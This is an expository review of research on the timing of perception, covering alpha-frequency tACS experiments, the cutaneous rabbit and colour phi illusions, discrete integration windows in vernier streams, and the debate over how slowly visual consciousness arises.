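A recording made after the current stops may miss a shift that lasts only during stimulation. Recording during stimulation is difficult because the current swamps the brain's own signal at the same frequency. *Binding Mechanisms in Visual Perception and Their Link With Neural Oscillations*, a review, describes an experiment in which Minami and Amano did so using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. They applied tACS 1 Hz above or below IAF while people watched the border that seems to jitter. The apparent rate of the jitter changed in the same direction as the current's frequency, but the alpha rhythm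 shifted as intended in only 6 of 12 people. This is the closest link between a measured shift and a change in what people see, though the rate of an illusory jitter is not a measure of temporal resolution.

These currents may also be too weak to entrain the cortex, because skin and skull divert much of them. Santoni and colleagues estimated a peak field of 0.13 volts per metre in the brain, whereas experiments on monkeys suggest that entrainment typically needs about 0.3.

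### Other ways the stimulation could work

Current that spreads to the eyes can stimulate the retina and produce a faint flicker, which could act as sensory entrainment. Current also stimulates nerves in the skin, and a 2019 study by Asamoah and colleagues found that this can cause some of tACS's effects on the motor system. A rhythmic sensation on the scalp is a particular concern when the task involves touch, and sham stimulation that lasts only seconds does not control for it. Battaglini and colleagues argue that stimulation of the retina should have affected both sides of the visual field, and none of their participants reported seeing flicker. But they acknowledge that they had no control condition with the electrodes elsewhere on the head.

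An effect on one side could also come from attention. Santoni and colleagues found their effect for flashes on the right, which the left hemisphere processes. They cite studies in which alpha tACS over that hemisphere changed how people directed attention in space.

The order of the blocks also matters, because practice lowers thresholds, fatigue strengthens alpha, and the effects of one current may last into the next block. Santoni and colleagues left 40 minutes between blocks and used a Latin square, which puts each frequency first, second and third equally often. But in a single square with three conditions, each frequency is only ever preceded by one of the other two, so lasting effects would not average out. It is safer to test each frequency on a separate day.

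Alpha tACS affects more than temporal resolution. Mioni, Shelp and colleagues (2020), in *Modulation of Individual Alpha Frequency with tACS shifts Time Perception*, found that the stimulation alters judged duration. Neri, Catrambone and colleagues (2025), in *Individual alpha frequency tACS modifies the detection of space–time optical illusion*, report an effect on the rabbit illusion, in which later stimuli change where earlier ones seem to be.

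### What would settle the question

Stimulation at alpha frequencies can probably change how people perform on some timing tasks, and the rubber hand experiment makes this hard to dismiss. The evidence that it does so by changing the length of an alpha cycle is much weaker. None of these experiments showed both a shift in a person's alpha rhythm and a change of matching size in that person's temporal window.

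Schoffelen and colleagues call for evidence of a causal effect from consistent methods that do not depend on the experimenter's choices. In a decisive test, researchers would fix the analysis in advance and stimulate each person at several frequencies on separate days. If a person's 10 Hz rhythm follows the current, stimulation at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 Hz should produce windows of 125, 111, 100, 91 and 83 ms. The researchers would need to record the rhythm during stimulation and show that the window changes only in people whose rhythm changes speed, and in proportion to that change. They would also need about 40 people, rather than the 12 in the experiment with beeps, to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the narrowing of the window with the faster current in that experiment.

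Controls should include sham stimulation, stimulation at a frequency outside the alpha range, and an electrode placement that delivers similar current to the skin and eyes but not to the visual cortex. The task should have correct answers and test both combining and separating stimuli, as the grid task did. Participants should also do a visual task that involves no timing, because faster natural rhythms go with better performance even when there is only one stimulus.

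To test specifically for samples, experimenters could time the flashes to the imposed rhythm and see whether people answer differently when a new cycle begins between them. Ronconi and colleagues looked for an effect of this kind in their tACS experiment and found that accuracy did not reliably vary with the phase of the current.

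## Illusions in which a later event alters an earlier one

In 1972 the psychologists Frank Geldard and Carl Sherrick gave people five quick taps at the wrist, five in the middle of the forearm and five at the elbow. The taps felt evenly spaced along the arm, as if "a tiny rabbit were hopping from wrist to elbow" (quoted in *The Cutaneous Rabbit Effect*, 2017). Later taps made some of the wrist taps seem to land further up the arm.

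The alpha experiments test how far apart in time two events must be for people to perceive them as separate. Postdiction raises the question of whether the experience of an event is complete before later events can influence it.

### The cutaneous rabbit

Geldard's group found the illusion by accident. They had meant to study how the time between taps affects the distance people feel between them, but they set up the wrong sequence, and a surprised observer asked who had let the rabbit loose. In *What you saw is what you will hear*, Stiles, Li and colleagues (2018) write that each tap lasts 2 ms, with 40 to 80 ms between taps.

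Suppose the taps start 50 ms apart, with five at the wrist followed by more on the forearm. The first forearm tap then comes 200 ms after the second wrist tap, yet people feel that second tap slightly above the wrist. If the experimenters leave out the later taps, people feel all five at the wrist, as Dennett and Kinsbourne point out. Expecting the taps to move cannot explain the illusion, because people would have the same expectation when the taps stop early. The brain therefore cannot determine the reported position of the second tap until at least 200 ms after that tap.

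People might also say they felt a tap in the middle of the arm only because the taps moved from one end to the other. One group of experimenters tested this by giving people three taps and asking whether any had landed at a middle position.

| Where the three taps landed | Reports of a tap in the middle |
|---|---|
| One end, middle, other end | 81% |
| One end twice, then the other end (the rabbit) | 82% |
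| One end once, then the other end twice | 43% |
| Same place three times | about 15% |

The last two taps were 100 ms apart in every sequence, and the first came 800 ms before the second. In the third sequence the taps changed position only during the long gap, which is too long for the illusion, but people still reported a middle tap 43 per cent of the time. Much of the apparent effect may therefore come from a readiness to say "yes" when taps move. The difference between 82 and 43 per cent is better evidence of an illusion. That difference was no longer significant when the last two taps were 300 ms apart.

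The experimenters then gave ten people a rabbit sequence and a sequence with a real middle tap, and asked which contained the real tap. They chose correctly 59 per cent of the time, which did not differ significantly from guessing. With so few people, this shows only that the real and illusory taps feel similar.

### A preference for slow movement

*A Bayesian Perceptual Model Replicates the Cutaneous Rabbit* (Goldreich, 2007) explains the illusion as a reasonable guess from poor information. People can locate a light tap on the forearm only to within about 1 cm, and most things that touch the skin, such as clothing, stay still or move slowly. If two taps in quick succession seem to come from places far apart, a small error in locating them is more likely than something moving quickly along the arm. The best guess therefore shifts the perceived position of each tap towards the other.

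The model is Bayesian, which means that it combines the evidence from the senses with a *prior*, an expectation about what is likely before the evidence arrives. Goldreich and Tong (2013), in *Prediction, Postdiction, and Perceptual Length Contraction*, set out the mathematics. Let s be the uncertainty about each tap's position, v the typical speed the brain expects, t the time between the taps, and L the distance between the positions the senses register. The felt distance is

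L ÷ (1 + 2(s/vt)²).

In their example, the senses register taps at 3 cm and 7 cm along the arm, 0.15 seconds apart, with s = 1 cm and v = 10 cm per second. At that speed an object would cover 1.5 cm in that time, much less than the 4 cm registered. The formula gives 4 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.44), or about 2.1 cm. Each tap moves almost 1 cm towards the other, so the person feels them at about 4 cm and 6 cm.

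The felt distance depends strongly on the time between the taps:

| Time between taps | Felt distance when the senses register 4 cm |
|---|---|
| 50 ms | 0.4 cm |
| 100 ms | 1.3 cm |
| 150 ms | 2.1 cm |
| 300 ms | 3.3 cm |
| 500 ms | 3.7 cm |

In a longer series, the effect spreads backward from tap to tap. The jump from the fifth tap at the wrist to the sixth on the forearm shifts the felt position of the fifth up the arm. The fifth is then felt some distance from the fourth, so the fourth shifts too, and so on with decreasing strength. When Geldard used 15 taps 300 ms apart, people felt them where they landed. At 50 ms the first ten seemed to move steadily up the arm, and at 20 ms the series seemed to start partway up. The model reproduces this pattern fairly well.

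Only the ratio of s to v matters, and a ratio of about 0.1 seconds fits several experiments on the forearm. The theory also correctly implies that a visual version of the rabbit works at the edge of vision, where people locate things poorly, and not at the centre. Its weak point is the prior. Nobody has measured how fast things usually move across the skin, so Goldreich and Tong chose a value that fits the illusion. They also matched the 15-tap results more closely by letting the uncertainty vary along the arm, which makes a good fit easier to get.

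In this model the earlier tap shifts the later one as much as the later one shifts the earlier. Kilgard and Merzenich found shifts in both directions when they used two taps at each of two places, so the rabbit involves prediction as well as postdiction. Both taps also shifted towards whichever part of the arm people were attending to. The model explains this if attention makes a tap's position more certain, so that the tap moves less.

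Goldreich and Tong offer their theory as an improvement on Dennett and Kinsbourne, who said that the brain settles on the simplest interpretation of the taps. Dennett and Kinsbourne did not explain what makes one interpretation simpler than another or why the time between taps matters. But one can't tell from Goldreich and Tong's model whether the person feels anything before the brain settles on the taps' positions.

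### The rabbit in the brain

Blankenburg, Ruff and colleagues (2006), in *The Cutaneous Rabbit Illusion Affects Human Primary Sensory Cortex Somatotopically*, looked for brain activity corresponding to the illusory taps. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow in the brain. The primary somatosensory cortex, the first area of the cortex to process touch, contains a map of the body, so they could find the part that responds to the middle of the forearm. They then gave people nine electrical pulses in 400 ms. In one sequence, three pulses came near the wrist, then three in the middle of the forearm, then three near the elbow. In the rabbit sequence, the first six came near the wrist and the last three near the elbow. A control sequence used the same two places in the order wrist, elbow, wrist, which does not produce the illusion.

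People reported a touch on the middle of the forearm in 90 per cent of rabbit trials and 93 per cent of trials with a real touch there. The part of the brain's map of the body for that spot was about equally active in both cases, and more active than in the control. Areas at the front of the brain were more active during the illusion than during real touch, and might help to produce the illusion.

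This result bears on Dennett and Kinsbourne's claim that once the brain has concluded that something moved, it has no need to fill in the steps between, because there is no inner viewer to look at them. Blankenburg and colleagues found activity where filling in should occur. *Neural correlates of consciousness* describes a similar finding in vision, where the cortex is active along the path of an apparent movement although nothing appeared there, and attributes it to signals from higher visual areas. The brain evidently does more than record a bare conclusion, but the activity could be part of how it represents that conclusion rather than a display for an inner viewer. Blood flow also changes too slowly to show whether the activity began before or after the person felt the taps.

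### Rabbits beyond one arm

If the illusion arose only within the brain's map of the skin, it should stay on the skin and on one side of the body, since each half of the brain maps the opposite side. The three-tap experiments also included taps on different arms. A tap on the left arm could shift where people felt an earlier tap on the right arm. When the first two taps came on one arm and the third on the other, people reported a tap at the middle position, on the first arm, 68 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent in the control. They did not reliably feel a tap jump from one arm to the other.

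In *The "Cutaneous Rabbit" Hopping out of the Body*, people held a stick across the tips of their two index fingers and received the taps through it. They felt taps along the stick between their fingers, where they have no skin. The brain must therefore take account of objects and the position of the body as well as its map of the skin. Goldreich and Tong report that Asai and Kanayama (2012), in *"Cutaneous Rabbit" Hops Toward a Light*, found that vision also affects the illusion. People felt it more consistently when a light flashed where the displaced tap usually seems to land.

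Stiles and colleagues produced a version of the rabbit illusion with lights and sounds, building on the illusion in which two beeps make one flash look like two. A flash appears with a beep, a second beep follows alone, and then another flash appears with a third beep. People see an extra flash with the second beep, between the positions of the two real ones. In one experiment the first flash was always in the centre and the last was randomly to the left or right, so people could not know where to place the extra flash until the last one appeared. In a second illusion, the middle flash is real but has no beep, and the flash and beep that follow can stop people from seeing it. Each experiment tested only five to eight people, but the results suggest that postdiction can combine information from different senses.

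### Brain rhythms and the visual rabbit

In *Postdiction*, Grabot, Kayser and van Wassenhove (2021) showed people three flashes at the edge of vision, the first two in one place and the third in another. They chose a timing at which people saw the second flash between the two places on about half the trials. Using MEG and EEG together, they compared brain activity before those trials with activity before the rest. The flashes were the same in both kinds of trial, so a difference in activity beforehand might help explain why people saw them differently.

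When alpha power at the front and top of the brain was high before the flashes, people prone to the illusion tended to report it more often, and those who were not prone to it tended to report the true position more often. The phase of alpha further back in the brain also differed between trials with and without the illusion. Grabot and colleagues suggest that power reflects the strength of a person's prior, in this case an expectation of constant speed, and that phase affects the certainty of the evidence. The analysis covered only 13 people, and it measured each person's prior by how often they reported the illusion, which could also reflect a habit of answering "yes". Each sequence ran either towards or away from the centre of vision, at random, so activity before the first flash could not reflect the position of the last and therefore cannot be the revision itself, though it might make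 a revision more likely.

The 2025 tACS experiment on this illusion adds little about timing. It compared stimulation at each person's alpha frequency with a randomly varying alpha-range current and a sham current. When the flashes were 500 ms apart, people located the second flash correctly more often during stimulation at their alpha frequency than during the sham, but at 250 ms the stimulation had no significant effect. The researchers take this as evidence that attention contributes to postdiction. But the flashes always moved outwards, so people could have predicted where the last one would appear. The researchers also never set the regular current above or below a person's own frequency, so they could not test whether the speed of the rhythm matters.

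### Colour phi and the flash-lag experiment

The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what would happen to the apparent movement between two spots, lit in quick succession, if the spots had different colours. Kolers and von Grünau tested this in 1976. When a red spot was followed by a green one, people saw a single spot start to move and abruptly change from red to green about halfway, an effect known as *colour phi*. They could use a pointer to show where the change had seemed to happen.

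The green spot appeared 200 ms after the red one. Until then, nothing in the display indicated that there would be movement, in which direction, or what colour the spot would become. Yet people report seeing the spot turn green before it reaches the green spot's location. They report this on the first trial, so they have not learned to expect it.

In 2000, David Eagleman and Terrence Sejnowski used the flash-lag illusion to test how later movement affects what people see. A ring moved along a circular path, and a white disc flashed inside it. The ring's movement before the flash was the same on every trial, but afterwards it continued, stopped or reversed. The ring seemed to be ahead of the flash when it continued, aligned with the flash when it stopped, and displaced in the new direction when it reversed. Movement during roughly the first 80 ms after the flash affected where the ring seemed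 to be.

This is strong evidence against one popular explanation, that the brain makes up for its own delays by predicting where a moving object will be. The movement before the flash was always the same, so the prediction should have been the same too. Eagleman and Sejnowski concluded that the brain uses what happens after the flash to work out where the ring was when the flash appeared. However, people might become aware of flashes more slowly than of moving objects. They would then see the flash together with a later position of the ring, and the brain would not have to revise anything. Colour phi and the rabbit are harder to explain this way, because people report something at a place where there was never a stimulus.

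### Delayed or overwritten experience

Dennett and Kinsbourne describe two ways the brain could produce colour phi. On the *Stalinesque* account, named after Stalin's show trials, the brain holds back the red spot until the green one arrives, adds the movement and then produces a conscious experience of the invented sequence. The person remembers this experience correctly. On the *Orwellian* account, named after the ministry that rewrites history in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the person first experiences a stationary red spot and then a stationary green one, but the brain immediately replaces this memory with a false memory of movement.

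Orwellian and Stalinesque theorists can both explain the expected result of a simple reaction-time test. If people are asked to press a button as soon as they see red, Dennett and Kinsbourne expect them to press just as quickly whether or not a green spot follows, and too quickly for the brain to have waited 200 ms. The Orwellian can say that people must have experienced the red spot before the green one appeared. The Stalinesque theorist can reply that the brain detected the red spot unconsciously and started the button press, and that the experience came later.

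The two accounts make the same predictions about what people say, what they remember and how quickly they respond. They can also match on when and where the brain adds the false movement, and differ only on whether this happens before or after the experience. Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that this is "a difference that makes no difference". In their *multiple drafts* model, different parts of the brain continually revise their versions of events, and no version is the official one. What people say they experienced may depend on exactly when they are asked, and no fact makes one answer the true record of the experience.

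The claim applies only to short intervals. If someone remembers on Monday seeing a woman at Sunday's party who was not there, the error is plainly in memory. When the interval between the two spots is somewhat longer, people can tell that they saw two separate spots and only afterwards had a sense that one must have moved.

Each account has a problem. *Escape from the Cartesian Theater* raises the question of how long experience has to wait if it waits for possible revisions. The rabbit illusion requires a wait of 200 ms, and some effects in vision last more than 300 ms. The same paper also raises the question of why experience does not seem jumbled if every early version is conscious. The Orwellian can answer that people forget the jumble, but the early experiences would then be very hard to detect.

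In *The perceptual timescape*, White (2024) proposes a mechanism that fits neither account neatly. On this proposal, the brain keeps perceptual information for up to about a second, marked with how long ago each event happened. Information can enter this store without first being part of the perceived present, so the brain could add the spot's movement directly to the recent past. The person would sense that the spot had just moved, without having seen it move at the time and without losing an earlier experience. White deliberately leaves open whether the information in the store is conscious.

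Dennett and Kinsbourne claim that no report or behaviour could show which account is right. They also claim that neither account is right, because there is no fact to discover. If experiences are brain states, the second claim does not follow from the first, and the same problem affects Prosser's similar argument about the three models of change. Two experiments give reason to doubt the first claim.

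### Reaction times to apparent motion

Cowan and Greenspahn (1995) showed people a target on the left, followed equally often by another on the left or by one on the right. When the second target was on the right, the target seemed to move continuously. People responded in one condition as soon as it seemed to reach the end of its path, and in the other as soon as it seemed to pass the middle. Reaction times were the same in both conditions.

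Fleming and Michel, who argue that visual experience is slow, use this result against the idea that people experience the second target first and the movement only later. If that were so, people should respond to the end of the path sooner than to the middle. Equal response times suggest that the experience of the whole movement arrives at once, as in the Stalinesque account.

But the brain could register that something is moving when it registers the second target, before it has worked out the path. People could use this impression of movement to respond to the middle, and experience the full path later. Cowan and Greenspahn considered this possibility themselves. A simpler explanation is that people learned to press the button whenever anything appeared on the right. That would be the fastest reliable strategy in both conditions, and it would produce equal reaction times regardless of what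 people experienced or when.

The result is also a problem for one version of the Stalinesque account, in which the brain edits the movement and then plays it back like a film. People would then experience the target passing the middle before it reached the end, so their responses to the middle should have been faster, provided that they were responding to the experience. A Stalinesque theorist can reply that people experience the whole path at once, or that the brain started both responses unconsciously.

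### Fast answers about masked stimuli

Lachter and Durgin studied *metacontrast*, in which a shape can seem invisible when a later shape closely surrounds its position. In a typical display, a disc is followed by a ring that fits around it.

People in these experiments had to distinguish a target followed by a mask from two masks in a row. They did much better when they had to answer quickly than when they answered slowly, even though people usually make more mistakes when they hurry. Information about the target was evidently available for a short time and then lost.

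On the Orwellian reading, people briefly saw the target, and quick answers reported the experience before it disappeared. This fits the idea that conscious perception starts early but is at first incomplete and open to revision. On the Stalinesque reading, unconscious processing guided the quick answers, and the slow answers reflected what people consciously saw, which never included the target. Dennett and Kinsbourne's explanation of metacontrast also allows for the result. They had suggested that information about the disc can influence a report only briefly, and they saw no good reason to call the early state either conscious or unconscious.

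So the experiment does not refute their claim, but it rules out any version of the Stalinesque account on which the mask removes the target before it can influence a deliberate answer. The remaining versions need unconscious processing that can follow instructions, tell two displays apart and choose the right response. Researchers dispute whether it can do all this. Much of the supposed evidence comes from people with brain damage who respond accurately to things they say they cannot see, and some researchers think these people have weak conscious vision and are reluctant to report it.

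## Long integration windows and two-stage models

In the cutaneous rabbit and colour phi, an event about 200 ms later changes what people report. Psychologists in Lausanne have studied a similar effect that can last more than twice as long. They argue that the brain unconsciously processes what we see for up to 450 ms, and that we then become conscious of the result all at once.

### An offset carried along a stream

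A *sequential metacontrast* display begins with a vertical line, shown for 20 ms, made of two short segments, one above the other. When the lower segment is shifted slightly to the left or right, psychologists call the pair a *vernier* and the shift its *offset*. After a 30 ms blank, a pair of flanking lines appears, one on each side. A new pair then appears every 40 ms, each a little further out. People see two streams of lines moving away from the centre, but they do not see the first line because the later lines mask it.

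People do not see the first line, but if it is the only one offset, the straight moving lines that follow look offset in the same direction. The visual system seems to treat each stream as a single moving object and to assign the offset to that object. If one of the later lines is also offset, the two offsets combine. People judge the direction better when both offsets point the same way, and opposite offsets cancel.

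Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019), in *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, measured how far apart in time two offsets can be and still combine. They first adjusted the offset size for each person so that they judged the direction of a single offset correctly about 75 per cent of the time. Ten people then attended to one 750 ms stream and pressed a button for left or right.

When the second offset was opposite to the first and came 290 or 450 ms later, answers matched the first offset about half the time, which is chance. At 570 ms, they matched it about 25 per cent of the time. People then reported the second offset about as well as if it had appeared alone, so the two offsets no longer combined.

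The researchers then explained the display and asked the same people to report the first offset and ignore the second. At 290 ms nobody could do it, and at 450 ms about half could. Twelve new people also failed at every gap from 50 to 290 ms. The combination is therefore mandatory for at least 290 ms in everyone tested, and for 450 ms in some people.

But a score of 50 per cent has two possible explanations. The offsets may cancel, so that the person sees straight lines and guesses. Or the person may detect both offsets but be unable to tell which came first, and so match the first one half the time. The better performance with two offsets in the same direction fits either explanation, since two offsets give two chances to detect one. Michel and Doerig, in *A new empirical challenge for local theories of consciousness*, note that people describe a continuous stream with one offset and never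 report several, which favours the view that the offsets are combined. The experiments allowed only the answers "left" and "right", and adding "no offset" would test this more directly.

### Close offsets that do not combine

In the most important experiment, the stream contained three offsets. The first came at the start, the second at 330 ms in the opposite direction, and the third at 490 ms in the same direction as the first. The researchers asked participants to report either the first offset or a later one, without telling them that there were three. The table shows how often answers should match the direction of the first and third offsets, depending on which offsets combine.

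| Offsets that combine | Asked for the first offset | Asked for a later offset |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | About 50% | Well above 50% |
| Second and third | Well above 50% | About 50% |
| All three | Well above 50% | Well above 50% |

The results matched the top row, except that the third offset slightly influenced answers about the first. So the first two offsets combined across 330 ms, while the second and third stayed separate even though they were closer together both in time (160 ms) and on the screen.

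A sliding window of fixed length cannot produce this result. A window long enough to hold the first two offsets will also hold the last two at some moment. A window of between 160 and 330 ms will combine only the last two, and a shorter one will combine none. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues conclude that the window has fixed edges, one of them between 330 and 490 ms.

In a further experiment, the first line was straight and two later lines had opposite offsets. People could report each offset separately when the two came at 330 and 490 ms, but not when they came at 50 and 210 ms, even though the time between them (160 ms) and their distance apart on the screen were the same in both cases. The first window must also start with the stream, because if it started with the first offset, the offsets at 330 and 490 ms would have shared a window.

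A sliding window that is long at first and then shrinks would not explain the last experiment, in which offsets at about 490, 610 and 770 ms combined with one another, although the last two were again 160 ms apart. The window would have to shrink around 450 ms and then lengthen again, which amounts to a boundary at that point.

This is better evidence for discrete windows than the two-flash experiments or the wagon-wheel illusion, but it has limits. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues analysed data from only 8 to 10 people in each experiment, which they justify by the large effect. In the experiment with three offsets, they excluded two of the 11 people tested because those two did not combine the first two offsets in a preliminary condition. This was reasonable, since the test depends on that combination, but it means the result describes people whose windows were already known to end at about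 the right time. The display also starts abruptly on an empty screen, and the researchers say that nobody yet knows how or when a window starts in ordinary viewing.

### Magnetic pulses and late cues

Other experiments have changed people's reports without adding anything to a moving stream. Scharnowski and colleagues (2009) flashed two verniers with opposite offsets in the same place, one immediately after the other. The pair lasted 60 ms, and people saw a single vernier. The experimenters balanced the two so that people reported each direction equally often. They then applied transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a magnetic pulse from a coil held against the head briefly disturbs the cortex beneath it.

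Early pulses over the visual cortex made people report the direction of the second vernier more often, and later pulses made them report the direction of the first more often. Papers that cite the experiment put the latest effective pulse at between 320 and 420 ms. Herzog and colleagues give 400 ms, about seven times as long as the verniers lasted. Since a pulse could shift reports toward either vernier, the visual system probably kept some separate information about both rather than just their average.

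Herzog and colleagues infer that people cannot have been conscious of the fused vernier before 400 ms. But a late pulse might have disturbed a memory of the vernier, or the process of deciding which way it leaned, after the person had already seen it. Each vernier was also brief and only slightly offset, so a small disturbance could change the answer.

A late event can also improve perception. Sergent and colleagues (2013) showed people faint stimuli, then used a cue to draw their attention to where the stimulus had been. A cue up to 400 ms after the stimulus had gone made people better at identifying it and more likely to say they had seen it. Thibault and colleagues (2016) asked people to report the tilt of a striped patch. The cue reduced the number of answers that looked like guesses but did not make the other answers more precise. Some researchers conclude that the cue brought into consciousness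 a stimulus that would otherwise have stayed unconscious.

Phillips, the extensional theorist, doubts this. The division of answers into guesses and precise reports depends on a statistical model with disputed assumptions. People may already have been dimly conscious of the patch before the cue, which may only have strengthened their fading memory of it. Their higher visibility ratings do not rule this out, because they gave the ratings after the cue.

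### What interrupts a window

If the brain sorts input into windows, we should be able to find out what starts and ends them. In *Temporal windows of unconscious processing cannot easily be disrupted*, Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2024) tried three kinds of interruption with the same moving lines.

In the first experiment, a square flashed for 100 ms, and the stream began after a 100 ms blank. If the flash had started a window that kept running, that window might have ended between the two opposite offsets and prevented them from combining, but they combined as usual. The stream may have started a new window, but the flash's window could also have ended before the stream began or lasted long enough to contain both offsets.

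In the second experiment, a large ring appeared around the stream soon after it started, but this did not change how the offsets combined. The group had earlier found that offsets still combined when the eyes moved between them, which suggests that combination depends on what the visual system treats as one object rather than on a steady image in the eye.

In the third experiment, Vogelsang and colleagues removed three successive lines from the attended stream. Earlier work had shown that offsets before and after such a gap do not combine. They asked whether the gap also starts a new window. If it did, two opposite offsets after the gap, which normally fall on either side of the 450 ms edge, should fall in the same window and cancel. But people could still report the last offset about as well as without the gap.

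Vogelsang and colleagues therefore distinguish the *processing window*, the whole period before a percept forms, from integration, which happens only between stimuli that belong together. This seems sensible, since a driver should not blend the paths of two cars just because both appear in the same half second. But it makes processing windows harder to test. Two offsets that combine must share a window, but offsets that stay separate may fall in different windows or share one and be treated as belonging to different objects.

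The length of the window also varies. In earlier experiments, the group found that it depended on how much the visual system had to process (*processing load*), not on the strength of the evidence in the stimulus. Therefore, 450 ms is an upper value for this task and not a constant of human vision.

### The two-stage model

These long windows seem hard to reconcile with fine temporal resolution. Herzog and colleagues cite an experiment in which people could see motion between two stimuli presented only 3 ms apart. A system that took a snapshot every 40 ms would usually put both stimuli in one snapshot, and a system that took one every 450 ms would separate them much less often.

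The *two-stage model* attributes the resolution and the delay to different stages. In the first, feature detectors analyse the input almost continuously and unconsciously, registering colour, shape and motion, as well as how long things lasted and which came first. In the second, the person becomes conscious of all these features together, at a single moment. The percept is like the description of a holiday as "three days in Tuscany, then four in Venice", which gives the order and length of the parts but takes far less time than the holiday.

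Herzog and colleagues suggest that a percept occurs in the second stage when activity in the visual system settles into an *attractor state*, a stable pattern towards which nearby patterns tend to move. Activity could settle quickly for simple scenes and slowly for ambiguous ones, so the second stage does not follow a regular clock. The brain needs this time because a flat image on the retina is compatible with many arrangements of objects, and later input helps to rule some of them out. Because the proposal does not tie each frame to a cycle of the alpha rhythm, the failure to find an alpha clock does not count against it.

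The model also accounts for postdiction. In colour phi, the brain has information about both spots before any percept forms, and a single moving spot best explains them. In *All in Good Time*, Herzog, Drissi-Daoudi and Doerig (2020) argue that long-lasting postdictive effects favour this model over both continuous perception and simple snapshots.

Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues turned the idea into a computer model of their experiments. Each position in the stream has a "memory box", which opens when a line appears there and collects evidence E about its offset according to

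dE/dt = −E/τ + s.

Here s is +1 for an offset in one direction, −1 for the other and 0 for a straight line, and τ sets how quickly the evidence leaks away. When the line disappears, the box closes and keeps its value. At the end of the window, the model adds up the boxes in the attended stream and passes the total, with some random noise, to a network that chooses left or right. Two equal and opposite offsets add up to zero, however far apart they are in the window.

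With a window of 425 ms, or 475 ms for people who still combined offsets at 450 ms, the model reproduced the results of all four experiments. Ordinary decision models, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a limit, fail because the evidence could reach that limit before the second offset appeared. But the researchers built the discrete window into the model and chose its length to fit the data, so the fit shows only that such windows are sufficient to explain the results. The equations also contain nothing about consciousness, and would make the same predictions if people experienced every line as it appeared and the total determined only what they could report.

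### The case for slow consciousness

Fleming and Michel used long-lasting postdiction in a broader argument about what conscious vision is for, published with 34 commentaries in June 2026. They reason that if an event can still change how someone perceives an earlier stimulus, the person cannot yet have been conscious of that stimulus. Each postdictive effect therefore sets a minimum delay for consciousness. If a mask shown 70 ms after a target can hide it, the delay is at least 70 ms. Two aligned line segments look misaligned if a rectangle appears between them up to 200 ms later, which raises the minimum to 200 ms. From the vernier experiments and the late cues, Fleming and Michel conclude that visual consciousness generally takes at least 350 ms.

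People often respond faster than this. They can move their eyes towards a picture of an animal in less than 150 ms, and a baseball thrown at 100 miles per hour reaches the batter in about 375 ms. On Fleming and Michel's view, unconscious vision must guide such responses, and conscious vision must be useful for something slower. They propose that conscious vision supports planning, which is worthwhile only for animals that can see far enough ahead to have time for it. Light travels much further through air than through water, so they suggest that visual consciousness evolved after vertebrates moved onto land, and that most aquatic animals lack it.

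They anticipated the Orwellian reply that people experience each offset and immediately forget it. In the vernier experiments, people attend to the stream, know what to look for and have no other task, yet they perform at chance. Researchers usually accept such evidence that people were not conscious of a masked stimulus. Fleming and Michel argue that anyone who rejects it for longer delays must explain why those cases are different.

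Michel and Doerig had used similar reasoning against *local theories* of consciousness, which hold that activity within the brain's sensory areas can be enough for experience. In the best-known version, Victor Lamme's local recurrence theory, a person becomes conscious of a feature when higher visual areas send signals back to lower ones, typically 100 to 150 ms after the stimulus. But the visual system seems to hold the first offset for up to 450 ms even though people cannot report it. A local theorist could say that they experience it anyway. Michel and Doerig reply that this would undermine much of the theory's support, which comes from masking experiments that treat failure to report a stimulus as evidence that people did not experience it.

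This is a difficulty for local theories, but how serious it is depends on where and how the brain holds the first offset. The experiments with moving lines did not record brain activity. The visual system might also keep a running total for the whole stream instead of storing each offset, in which case the first offset would have no lasting representation that could be conscious under a local theory. Scharnowski and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on this point, because the pulses acted on the visual cortex and could favour either vernier.

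### Objections to a single delay

Phillips, in one of the commentaries, rejects the assumptions in Fleming and Michel's argument that people become conscious of a whole stimulus at one speed and that they do so at a definite moment. People detect that something is moving before they can make out its details, and some details take longer than others. Conscious perception could therefore begin quickly with a partial percept, which the brain then fills in and revises.

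The experiments with moving lines tested only whether people could report a tiny sideways shift. The results would be the same if people saw the lines begin to spread outwards after 150 ms, with the shift still undecided. The data therefore don't show that people must wait 450 ms to see the stream at all.

In *On the speed of conscious perception*, Turner, Hogendoorn and Gwilliams similarly object that Fleming and Michel confuse the length of an integration window with the time at which experience occurs. They propose *timeline* models instead, in which the brain always has a best estimate of both current and recent events, and updates the whole estimate as new input arrives. When the second offset appears, the brain revises its estimate of how the stream has looked so far. Experience could follow these updates with little delay, and people would still be unable to report the first offset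 afterwards.

Turner and colleagues also question why consciousness would take so long. When each eye receives a different image, brain activity that matches what the person consciously sees forms in about 150 ms. People can repeat meaningless strings of speech sounds within about 200 ms. A defender of slow consciousness can reply that all this happens unconsciously, and Turner and colleagues accept that behaviour alone could not refute this. They conclude that the speed of consciousness is unresolved.

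In *Too slow to see* (2026), Arstila and Railo propose a delay of about 200 ms, which they think is early enough for conscious vision to guide action. They object that Fleming and Michel rely on rare postdictive effects. This is a good objection to the word "generally". If the visual system settles faster when a scene is clear, as Herzog and colleagues' own model allows, the longest delay ever found is weak evidence about the usual one. Fleming and Michel acknowledge that 450 ms may be an extreme case and that the delay may vary with attention and stimulus position. But then a minimum of 350 ms for most vision needs evidence from ordinary scenes.

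De Jong, in *Conscious vision*, accepts that the move onto land could have shaped the timing of conscious vision, but thinks Fleming and Michel's model is too discrete and serial because of conceptual problems in the interpretation of postdiction. Herzog and Doerig, in *Silver bullets and sensory horizons*, point out that a system could carry out the functions Fleming and Michel assign to consciousness, such as planning with a model of the world, without being conscious. A slow process could therefore be useful for planning without that making it conscious.

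In their response, Fleming and Michel clarified how they connect postdiction with experience and planning, and maintained that the distance an animal can see constrains theories of consciousness and leads to testable predictions. In their original argument, they predicted that the brain keeps a window open longer when sensory signals are less reliable. The earlier finding by Vogelsang and colleagues, that window length depended on processing load and not on the strength of the evidence, seems to count against this, at least for the moving lines.

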